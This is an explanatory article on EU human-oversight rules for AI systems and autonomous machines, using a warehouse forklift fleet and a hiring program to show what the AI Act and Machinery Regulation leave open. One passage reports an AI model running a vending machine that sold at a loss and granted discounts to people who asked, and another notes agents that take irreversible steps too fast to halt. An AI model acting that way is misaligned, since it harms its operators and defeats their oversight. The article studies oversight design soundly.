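# Human oversight requirements for AI and robotic systems, and why their timing and method are often left to user manuals

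## What a human oversight duty has to settle

Human oversight of an AI system or an autonomous machine means that people monitor it while it runs, understand it well enough to disregard or correct what it produces, and can stop it. In the European Union, the duty to make this possible comes mainly from two laws. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems according to the risk of their use, and the Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers machines, including robots and driverless vehicles inside workplaces. Both describe the aim of oversight in general terms. The legislators mostly left others to decide how often a person must look at the screen, how many machines they must watch, and how quickly they must react. These details are often found in the user manual, if they are specified at all.

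### One supervisor and twelve trucks

In a hypothetical warehouse, one person supervises twelve driverless forklift trucks from a screen as they move pallets. Companies already sell systems that work this way. Forkliftaction's *Third Wave unveils fleet management system* (2024) reports that the American firm Third Wave Automation launched software that lets a single operator manage several high-reach trucks at once. MHI Solutions' *Teleoperations Enabling Remote Options for Warehouse Workers* (2021) describes a set-up in which an operator, who may be thousands of miles away, monitors vehicles at several sites and steps in when one of them stops at an obstacle it cannot handle.

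Suppose the employer tells this person to "oversee the fleet". That leaves nearly everything open. A complete duty would settle at least the following:

- Who watches: a named person on each shift or whoever sits nearest the screen, with what training, for how many trucks, and who stands in during a break.
- What they see: a map with twelve moving dots, live camera pictures, a list of alarms, or the reason why a truck has stopped.
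- When and how often they look: all the time, every few minutes, or only when a truck raises an alarm.
- How fast they must respond: within seconds, within minutes or by the end of the shift, and whether the clock starts at the alarm or at the event behind it.
- What they may do: stop one truck or all of them, steer a truck by remote control, overrule its route, close an aisle, or only telephone somebody on the floor.
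- What happens if nobody responds: the truck waits, carries on slowly, shuts down, or passes the alarm to a second person.

The answers depend on one another. If checking one truck properly takes five seconds, a round of twelve takes a minute, and each truck runs unwatched for 55 seconds of it. At two metres per second, a truck covers 110 metres in that time. A supervisor on such a round cannot be relied on to protect a pedestrian who steps into the aisle, so the truck's sensors and brakes have to do that. The supervisor handles slower problems, such as a blocked aisle or a recurring fault. If an alarm calls the supervisor whenever a truck stops, the round matters less, but oversight then depends on the alarm going off when it should.

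In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turned much the same questions into a form for developers, deployers, auditors and regulators. It records who oversees the system and with what authority, which signals reach them, how often they monitor, how they decide, how they intervene, and where they escalate problems they cannot solve. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, two people held the title of overseer, and writing down their roles and decision thresholds exposed the risk that each would leave the work to the other. However, the form requires only a type of monitoring frequency (continuous, scheduled, or after some trigger), not a figure, so a company could complete it without telling its overseer whether they have ten seconds or ten minutes to act.

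Oversight can be precisely specified and still be ineffective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight and derive four conditions that the overseer has to meet. The first is causal power, meaning that some action available to the overseer would really change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives them only a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. The third is self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to supervise that any normal person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must want to reduce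 the risk. This last condition can't be taken for granted. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warned that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. For example, a supervisor whose bonus depends on pallets per hour has a reason to restart a stopped truck without properly checking why it stopped.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

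A company can oversee its trucks in different ways. It can make each truck stop before every lift until a supervisor presses a key. It can let the trucks work on their own while a supervisor watches and can intervene. Or it can have no live supervision and instead have a manager read the logs every Friday, then change routes or speed limits for the following week.

Engineers and lawyers commonly say "human in the loop" for approval and "human on the loop" for watching, but they use the phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the loop metaphor with a causal test of whether the process would produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a necessary step, which they compare to a gate. If it would, but the person can prevent, change or override the output, the person's role is corrective, which they compare to a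 switch. They apply the test to two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation that look almost alike. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The scale treats this difference as one more increase in machine authority, but under the causal test the human's role changes in kind, from a necessary step to a corrective one.

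If the supervisor is away and doesn't respond, an approval rule keeps the pallet on the floor, while a veto rule lets the lift go ahead. A company that picks one of these rules has therefore already answered the last question on the list, possibly without noticing. Stopping is not always safe. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, where a delayed diagnosis is one of the risks.

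Corrective involvement can also happen at different times. Baum and Laux separate live monitoring from periodic review, and the difference is whether a person can still act before the output takes effect. If an employer holds a day's rejection letters until someone checks them in the evening, the oversight is live but delayed. If someone reviews the letters on Friday, after they have gone out, the review can only improve next week's letters. People can also set limits in advance and revise them with experience. Emergency braking happens too fast for any human to correct, but a person can adjust the distance at which it triggers. Large organisations may need several of these at once. In a hospital, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, a radiologist corrects an error in one AI-written report, a system designer monitors many cases for a gradual loss of accuracy, and a compliance officer can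 order retraining based on patients' reports.

Requiring a supervisor to approve every output does not ensure oversight. If no truck can lift a pallet until a supervisor presses a key, the supervisor might press it 600 times a shift and never once decline. Oversight requires that they would have refused a dangerous lift. If they press the key whatever the screen shows, the trucks do exactly what they would have done with no supervisor. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. By that definition, the person with the key may not be overseeing the trucks at all, while a colleague who watches all day and never touches a control may be doing so properly, provided that they would have stopped a dangerous lift.

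This is a proposal by two scholars, who say they are not trying to explain the AI Act's own terms. Other writers do treat the person who approves as the overseer. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines courts that might give the AI Act's oversight role to the judges who already review each output of a decision support system and then override, disregard or defer to it. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but note that this person must then check a process they are part of. They suggest adding an independent higher-level reviewer, or designing the system to show the person where independent benchmarks differ from their judgement.

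An inspector can verify the necessary step much more easily than the oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works in practice. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that somebody signed, but someone has to test whether that person would ever have refused, for instance by slipping in outputs known to be wrong.

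### How European product law divides the work

Both laws follow the usual pattern of European product regulation, in which the legislature sets the goals and others supply the technical detail. The forklift truck is a convenient example.

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out the goals as "essential health and safety requirements", which bind everyone who puts a machine on the European market. The machine must meet them when the user installs and maintains it properly and uses it as intended or in other reasonably foreseeable ways.

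A goal of this kind gives an engineer little to measure, so the European Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write harmonised standards. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, publishes the reference to a standard, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. If the standards fail to arrive or do not match the request, the Commission may under certain conditions issue common specifications, which have the same effect. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from the French occupational safety body, notes that there are not yet any harmonised standards for AI in machinery under the Regulation, but that the requirements still apply.

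Before sale, the manufacturer has to show that the machine meets the requirements. This is the conformity assessment, and who carries it out depends on the machine:

| Type of machine | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| In none of the categories listed in Annex I | The manufacturer, through its own production control |
| In Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer alone, if it built the machine to harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise an independent "notified body" takes part |
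| In Annex I, Part A | A notified body always takes part |

The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, by which it assumes responsibility for compliance, and affixes the CE marking.

Finally, the manufacturer supplies instructions for use. Under the Machinery Regulation, these must cover the machine's intended and proper use, the precautions to take, and how to keep it safe and fit for its purpose throughout its lifetime. They may be digital, but must then stay online for the machine's expected lifetime and for at least ten years. The instructions are probably the only document in this chain that the warehouse supervisor will open.

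Machinery law covers much less of what happens after the sale. The Regulation concerns design and construction, but Member States may add rules to protect people who install or use machines, as long as those rules do not lead to changes in the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

### Who is who

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation use different names for the company that supplies a system and the company that uses it. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and the employer that runs applications through it is a deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists such programs as high-risk, along with AI safety components of products.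 The deployer's own duties under the Act include assigning oversight to competent people.

Under machinery law, a manufacturer is anyone who makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under their own name, or who makes it for their own use. A warehouse company that builds its own trucks is therefore their manufacturer. So is a company that alters a finished truck, even through software alone, in a way that the original maker did not plan and that makes the truck dangerous enough to need certain new protective measures. The other party is the user, which the Regulation does not define. It defines only the "professional user", a natural person who operates machinery at work, and that describes the supervisor better than it describes the supervisor's employer. In practice, the employer buys the trucks, receives the instructions and decides how many screens one person gets. If the supervisor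 works for a remote-operation service in another country, that service also takes part in deciding the number of screens.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Act's oversight article therefore no longer applies directly to the driverless truck. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's oversight rules still cover the hiring program, starting on 2 December 2027. The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transitional provisions between the two, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by the farm machinery association CEMA. So companies are still preparing for both laws in December 2026.

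Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asked what has to be overseen under the Commission's draft of the AI Act, when, and by whom. She found gaps and unclear passages, and drew attention to the consequences of trusting providers too much to secure the means of oversight. Her questions also apply to the final Act and to machinery, where the warehouse list divides them into smaller ones, such as how many trucks one person watches and how many seconds that person has. The question for each item on the list is who decides it, if anyone does: the legislature, a standards committee, the manufacturer writing the manual, the employer drawing up the rota, or the supervisor alone at the screen.

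## What the AI Act says about oversight and what it leaves open

Most of the law on human oversight of the program that sorts job applications is in Article 14 of the AI Act. The first four of its five paragraphs cover, in broad terms, every high-risk system under the Act's main regime, from exam grading to emergency dispatch. The fifth covers only the remote identification of people, such as face recognition on station cameras, and is far more exact. A short provision, Article 26(2), binds the employer who uses the program. The Digital Omnibus changed none of this wording.

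### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page settles some items on the warehouse list in general terms and leaves the rest open. Article 26(2) partly settles the first item, who watches.

| Provision | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1): people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | When: during use, so testing before sale is not enough | How often they look, and what counts as effective |
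| 14(2): oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Why they look | How fast they must respond, and how much risk may remain |
| 14(3): measures match the risks, the autonomy and the context of use | Who chooses the measures: the provider | How much oversight a given risk calls for |
| 14(4)(a): understand the system's capacities and limits, and "duly monitor" it | What they see: enough to notice anomalies | Which signals, at what intervals, on how many systems |
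| 14(4)(b): stay aware of automation bias | A danger the overseer must know about | What anyone must do to counter it |
| 14(4)(c): interpret the output correctly | What they see: an output they can make sense of | How much explanation they get, and how long to read it |
| 14(4)(d): decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | What they may do | Whether the output takes effect if nobody acts |
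| 14(4)(e): intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | What they may do | When to stop it, how fast, and what happens if nobody does |
| 26(2): the deployer assigns competent, trained and authorised people and supports them | Who watches, in terms of quality | How many people, for how many systems, and who stands in |

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to build a system that people "can" oversee. The provider of a hiring program that people are able to oversee has met that duty even if the employer who buys it never looks at the screen. The paragraph also ties oversight to the period of use, but within that period a recruiter who reads every application and a manager who opens a report once a quarter can both say that they are overseeing the program. The word "effectively" should distinguish the two, but the Act does not define it. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed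 are one attempt to do so.

Paragraph 2 comes closest to implying a deadline. It says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks in normal use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A check that comes after the harm cannot prevent it. Suppose the program finishes its ranking at noon and the employer's mail system sends the rejections at six. A recruiter then has six hours to notice a bad ranking, decide what to do and hold the letters. If the letters leave within a minute, no recruiter can do all of that in time, and the provider needs a different measure, such as an automatic hold. An engineer could work out the time available for each kind of harm from the gap between the output and its effect, but Article 14 does not require anyone to do this or to record the answer.

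Paragraph 3 allows two types of measure. The provider can build oversight into the product, for instance with a screen that hides the program's score until the recruiter has given their own view. Or it can name measures for the employer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter reread one rejected application in twenty. In both cases the provider identifies the measure before the sale, without knowing how many applications a particular buyer will receive each month.

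The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Oversight must therefore increase with risk, but the article doesn't specify by how much. One provider might prescribe a review of 5% of rejections and its competitor a review of 50%, and both could call their measure commensurate. An authority that disagreed would have no figure in the article to cite. A provider may also use "either one or both" types of measure, so it could leave most of the work to the employer. Paragraph 4 limits this in practice, because an employer can hardly add a stop function to software that it did not write.

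The Act mentions the timing of human intervention in a recital, which explains the law's purpose and helps courts interpret it but does not create duties by itself. The recital, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page, calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". Timing therefore depends on a mechanism that the provider designs and on the judgement of the person reading it. In the hiring program, the mechanism could be an alert that appears when the share of women on the shortlist drops. An alert set at two percentage points might go off every day, and one set at twenty almost never, so the person who sets the threshold also decides, in effect, how often a human checks the shortlist.

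The recital also calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override. These limits are the closest the text comes to a rule for when the overseer is absent, because they work whether or not anyone is watching.

The five abilities in paragraph 4 apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The ability to monitor depends heavily on the review interval, because some failures show up in a single output and others only across many. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The model repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked, and the business lost money. Somebody approving sales one at a time might have let each discount through, while a look at the weekly accounts would probably have exposed the pattern. A vending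 machine is not a high-risk system, but a hiring program can go wrong in the same gradual way, and an employer that checks every rejection but never looks at the totals could miss the problem.

The provider only has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning on the login screen would arguably be enough. The paragraph does not mention stronger measures, such as testing the recruiter with known errors.

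Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but it does not specify what happens if that person does nothing. A program that holds each letter until a recruiter approves it seems to satisfy the text, and so does one that sends each letter after 24 hours unless somebody objects. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch.

The stop function must halt the system "in a safe state". This is fairly easy for the hiring program, at least for a few days, because applications pile up and nobody receives a letter. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it will be so easy for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Their examples include an agent that manages a whole recruitment process and chooses its own tools for checking candidates. An automatic shut-off works only if somebody foresaw the event that should trigger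 it. Undoing the agent's work requires an earlier safe state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has taken irreversible steps. People may also be unable to follow an agent that works much faster than they do. A company that builds its system on another firm's model often lacks the information about that model it needs to explain the outputs to an overseer.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that paragraph 4 rests on naive assumptions about how far people can follow and halt such systems. If they are right, the paragraph could mean that nobody may sell an agent for high-risk uses until its provider can make it understandable and stoppable. It could also mean that the words "as appropriate and proportionate" limit the duty to whatever is feasible. The first reading fits the paragraph's purpose better, but the wording allows the second.

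### The employer's duty to assign the right people

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Together, the two articles make the provider responsible for making oversight possible and the deployer responsible for supplying the people. Authority matters because Sterz and colleagues treat the power to change the outcome as a condition of effective oversight. A recruiter who may only suggest that a manager reconsider a rejection does not have that power.

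Neither article sets a frequency, a response time or a number of systems per person. Suppose an employer appoints an experienced recruiter, trains her for two days, gives her written power to overrule the program, and then sends her 400 applications a day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds for each. She is competent, trained and authorised. A lawyer could argue that she lacks the "necessary support", or that oversight at this pace is not effective, but the argument would have to rely on adjectives such as "necessary" and "effective". The same problem would arise if the employer asked her to oversee three programs at once.

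Gardhouse and colleagues argue more strongly that the Act barely obliges deployers to carry out oversight at all. On their reading, the provider has to specify oversight measures, while the deployer's only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues do not think this general duty clearly extends to setting up complex oversight arrangements. They find such light obligations hard to justify because deployers are closest to what the system does in the real world.

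Their argument is most convincing where the instructions are vague. If the instructions state that two recruiters must review each day's rejections before the letters go out, an employer who skips the review is not using the program as instructed. If they mention only "appropriate human review", it is hard to say what the employer has failed to do.

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did weaken a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to ensure as far as possible that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with an understanding of its risks. They must now take measures that "support the development" of literacy, but do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators explained that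 a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened small ones. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives.

An office worker who drafts emails with a chatbot falls under Article 4 alone. The recruiter who oversees the hiring program falls under both Article 4 and Article 26(2), and her employer must ensure that she has the competence and training the task needs. The disclaimer about individual literacy applies only to the duty in Article 4, so an employer could not use it to excuse an untrained overseer. However, Article 26(2) will not apply to hiring programs until December 2027. Until then, an employer that puts an unprepared person in charge of the program can breach only Article 4, which already applies but imposes the weaker duty.

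### Two people for every remote match

Article 14 has to cover both software that ranks emergency calls, where a minute's delay can kill someone, and software that grades exams, where a teacher could take a week to check the marks. No single interval fits both, which is a reasonable case for keeping the article vague. But the legislature could instead have written separate rules for separate uses, as it did once in Article 14(5).

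This paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define by three conditions. The system's purpose must be to establish who somebody is, without that person's active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Cameras on the ceiling of a metro station meet the second condition, but a ticket gate that passengers deliberately walk up to does not. Active involvement means taking part knowingly, for example by standing in a marked zone and facing the sensor, so being told about the cameras is not enough. A border gate that compares a traveller's face only with their passport photo falls outside the definition, unless it also checks the face against a criminal database.

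Suppose a stadium operator uses its cameras after a fight to look for known offenders. Under Article 14(5), the operator may not act on a match, for example by banning the person, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule settles several points that the rest of Article 14 leaves open. It sets a minimum number of reviewers and requires both to finish before the operator acts, which makes the review a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. It also sets a default, since the operator cannot act on the match if one of the two does not respond.

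The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it is independent of the first. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their judgements are independent, both will be wrong about one false match in a hundred. If the second checker goes along with the first, the rate stays at one in ten. The article does not specify how to keep the two checks separate, or whether the second checker may see the first one's answer.

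Recital 73 makes the two-person check less demanding. The two people may belong to the same organisation or to different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The procedure should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic entries in the system's log may be enough to record both checks. The log can show that two people pressed "confirm", but if they did so two seconds apart, that would suggest the second person never looked at the picture. The Act sets no minimum time for looking, so even its most specific oversight rule sets only the order of the steps and leaves others to decide how long each should take.

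Systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person check, but only where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception is hard to reconcile with Recital 73, which justifies the check by the serious consequences of a wrong match. The European Commission lists software that finds public figures in broadcasters' archives as an example of high-risk remote identification. If the final guidelines keep that example, a broadcaster could need two people to confirm a match in old footage before acting on it, while an exempt police force in the same country would need only one before stopping a suspect.

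### When the rules start, and what guidance exists

Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and remote identification. For AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Machinery follows a separate route. The legislators postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The standard on human oversight is still a draft.

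Some systems will be exempt from the duty for longer. The European Parliament and Council's amending regulation allows a provider to keep selling a type and model of system without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the cut-off date and the design does not change significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring program in 2029 that Article 14 does not cover. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

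The Commission may also limit individual requirements of the Act, including Article 14 on oversight, for Annex I products covered by laws that already protect people at least as well as the Act does. By 2 August 2027, it must first specify where such laws exist, and no limit may reduce the overall level of protection.

Under the draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by promising that a human will take every final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A program meant for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter approves every result. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, prepare for somebody else's assessment, or improve work that a human has already finished. The human's role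 can help to show that a system fits one of those descriptions, but adding a human is not enough to obtain the exemption, and a system that profiles people cannot have it at all.

The draft also prevents providers from escaping the rules by splitting a system into parts. If several AI components together shape a decision about a person, the European Commission would classify them as one system, including when they are agents that pass tasks to each other. This matters for oversight because an overseer who sees only the last component's output may be unable to tell that an earlier one filtered out the best candidates.

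These guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. The European Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements, and notes that none of its guidelines are binding because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have done so or to have published any guidance on Article 14.

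The Commission has, however, begun work on a form that may make some deployers write down oversight details that Article 14 does not specify. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment in November and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out this assessment before they start using a high-risk system, and to describe in it how they will implement the oversight measures from the instructions for use. Once the template is final, they will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It would apply to a benefits office or a bank, but not to an ordinary private employer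 that uses a hiring program.

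## What machinery law says about supervising robots and autonomous machines

Article 14 of the AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do. Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation instead lists the only orders a remote supervisor may give a driverless truck, and it requires the truck to protect people without the supervisor's help.

These rules apply from 20 January 2027. The Regulation originally gave 14 January, but a correction in July 2023 changed the date. Dealers may keep selling trucks that reached the market before then under the older Machinery Directive. The Directive has no comparable rule on remote supervision, so many warehouses will probably run both trucks that meet the new rules and trucks that only meet the old ones for some years.

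### What the supervisor sees and which orders they may give

Section 3.1.1 of the annex defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. It defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" of such a machine, through a device that receives information or alerts and gives limited orders. The supervisor is the person responsible for that surveillance.

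Section 3.2.4 sets out how the supervisory function must work. For example, the supervisor might be in an office above the warehouse when a truck stops halfway down an aisle.

1. The truck must send enough information for the supervisor to have "a complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning. A dot on a map would hardly be enough, because it does not show whether the raised forks are resting against a shelf.
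2. The information must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require them to intervene, including situations that are only impending.
3. The supervisor may stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must not allow any other action.
4. These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the truck's movement and working area, and only while its protective devices are operational. A window or a camera will do for the view. If the scanner that detects people has failed, the supervisor cannot restart the truck from the office.
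5. If the supervisory function is not active, the truck must not be able to operate.

The third rule excludes ordinary remote driving. Suppose a truck is stuck at an obstacle, as in the set-up that MHI Solutions described. Backing it into an empty bay counts as a move to a safe position, but steering it round the obstacle to finish the delivery would require a separate remote-control mode. In that mode the person at the screen becomes a "driver", and the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time". The Regulation does not set this time. The same person could switch between supervisor and driver several times an hour, perhaps without noticing.

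Read literally, the fourth rule covers stopping as well as starting, so a supervisor whose camera picture failed would lose the use of the stop button when they might want it most. The legislators probably did not intend this. A designer can avoid the problem by making the truck stop by itself when the picture fails, and section 1.2.6 already requires that a lost network connection not lead to a hazardous situation.

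The fifth rule covers what happens when there is no supervision, which Article 14 does not. But the Regulation does not define "active". The word could mean that the device is switched on and connected, or that a person is logged in and ready to respond. If the supervisor goes to lunch and leaves the screen on, the twelve trucks may keep working under the first reading but must stop under the second. The words "non permanent" suggest the first, since a fleet that halted whenever its supervisor looked away would need permanent surveillance. But sending alerts to an empty office is hardly surveillance. A manufacturer could settle the matter by asking the supervisor to confirm their presence every 15 minutes and stopping the trucks if there is no answer, though the Regulation neither requires nor rules out such a check.

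All of section 3.2.4 also applies only "where relevant", as its opening words say. The Regulation does not list the machines for which a supervisory function is relevant, so the manufacturer must decide, presumably as part of its risk assessment. If the manufacturer reasonably concludes that a small floor-cleaning robot needs no remote supervisor, the robot has no supervisory function that could be inactive, and it may run with nobody watching.

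### The truck must protect people by itself

Section 3.3 requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when somebody gives orders through the supervisory function. If a supervisor presses "start" without noticing a colleague kneeling in front of an autonomous truck, the truck must still detect the colleague and stay where it is.

Section 3.3.3 gives the manufacturer two ways to provide this protection. The truck can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment determines whether it needs one or both. A warehouse where pickers walk the same aisles as the trucks can't fence the trucks in, so it must rely mainly on detection.

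Section 1.2.3 also allows a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without human intervention, provided that this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A truck that brakes for a pedestrian can therefore drive on once the pedestrian has left, and the supervisor may never know that it stopped. In Baum and Laux's terms, the law allows the supervisor to be a switch rather than requiring a gate.

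Section 1.2.1 sets two further requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The second requirement concerns what the machine must permit, so a truck that accepts corrections at any time meets it even when nobody is on duty to make one. The section does not specify who makes the correction, or whether a correction means a stop command or a software update.

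Such machines must also record data about the safety-related decisions of their software and keep it for one year. The data could show how often a truck failed to recognise a person and how the supervisor responded. However, the Regulation requires the recording only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. It does not give the employer or a workers' safety representative a right to see the data.

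### How often the supervisor has to look

The legislature left the timing of supervision almost entirely open. "Non permanent" means that the supervisor need not watch all the time, but the term sets no maximum interval between checks. The legislature could do this without leaving pedestrians unprotected because the truck handles immediate dangers.

One warehouse supervisor might oversee three trucks and answer every alert within ten seconds, while another oversees fifty, glances at the screen twice an hour and answers alerts within twenty minutes. If both sets of trucks send the required information and alerts, accept only the permitted orders, and stop when the supervisory function is inactive, both manufacturers can argue that they comply with section 3.2.4. The argument is weaker for the fifty-truck system, because an authority could object that fifty camera pictures do not give one person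 "a complete and accurate view". But neither section 3.2.4 nor Article 14 contains a figure that the authority could cite.

The Regulation does address one problem of supervising several machines. Each control unit must clearly identify the machine it controls, and an order must affect only that machine. This should prevent a supervisor from stopping truck 7 when they meant to stop truck 4. These requirements do not limit how many trucks one person may supervise.

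Annex III sets numerical requirements for some lifting equipment. As a general rule, a lifting chain should be able to carry four times its maximum working load, and a rope five times. A lifting machine rated for 1,000 kilograms or more must warn its driver of an overload. For most other risks, the annex states only the goal. The European Commission (2022) explained in the memorandum to its proposal that the older Directive is intentionally technology neutral and sets safety requirements without prescribing specific technical solutions. Technology neutrality is a good reason not to prescribe a type of camera, but a weaker reason not to require a stated response time, since the manufacturer could choose the number to suit the machine.

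Under the ergonomics rules in section 1.1.6, designers must reduce the operator's fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account principles that include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A design that relied on one person watching twelve moving trucks for eight hours would be hard to reconcile with this principle. Together with the alert duty and the words "non permanent", the principle suggests that the supervisor should be free to do other things and respond when a truck sends an alert.

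The same section limits this solution, because it tells designers to avoid a work rate set by the machine. If each of twelve trucks sends an alert every ten minutes, the supervisor receives one every 50 seconds, and the trucks set the pace of the work. A manufacturer can suppress minor alerts, but then the supervisor depends on the manufacturer's judgement of what is minor. The alerts must also cover "unforeseen" situations, which nobody can list in advance. A designer can probably do no better than to detect signs that something is wrong, such as a truck that has stood still for two minutes without a known reason.

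The ergonomics rules appear to protect the supervisor, but this is not entirely certain, because they refer to the "operator" and the annex defines "supervisor" separately. An operator is a person who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. Someone who starts, stops and moves a truck from a screen appears to fit that definition, and it would be odd if the rule on monitoring did not cover the person whose job is to monitor.

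### Robot arms and humanoids

Section 3.2.4 does not apply to a robot arm that welds car doors while fixed to the floor, even if the arm is as autonomous as a forklift truck. The section belongs to a chapter on risks from a machine's mobility. That chapter covers machines that must move while working or between working locations, and machines that stay put while working but have equipment that makes them easier to move. The fixed arm fits neither group because only its joints move.

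The arm still has to meet the general requirements. Before starting it, the operator must be able to check from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the arm must give a warning that leaves people time to get out or prevent the start. It normally needs an emergency stop, which must always be available and may back up other safeguards but not replace them. But if an engineer watches forty such arms from another city, no rule in section 3.2.4 limits the engineer's orders, requires the arms to send alerts, or requires them to stop when the connection to the engineer is switched off. Mounting an arm on a self-driving base brings it within the chapter, and the supervisory function rule can then apply. This difference makes some sense for an arm behind a fence, where people know which area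 to avoid, but less for one that works beside people without a fence.

The Regulation does not mention humanoid robots, so their treatment depends on what they do. A humanoid that carries boxes between shelves has to move while working. If it also has a mode in which its safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction, it fits the definition of autonomous mobile machinery, and section 3.2.4 applies where relevant. A humanoid torso bolted to a workbench would count as a fixed machine, even with the same hands and software.

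The rule is harder to apply to a walking humanoid than to a truck. A truck that loses drive power can brake and stand still. A humanoid that balances on two legs may fall if its motors lose power, possibly onto somebody, so its "safe state" might be a controlled crouch that takes several seconds. The supervisor's stop button would have to trigger that crouch. The limit on what a supervisor can order also matters more for a humanoid. A remote worker who takes over the robot's hands to free a jammed box is doing more than stopping it, starting it or moving it to a safe position, so the robot needs a remote-control mode. A company that relies on remote workers for such rescues cannot treat them all as supervisors.

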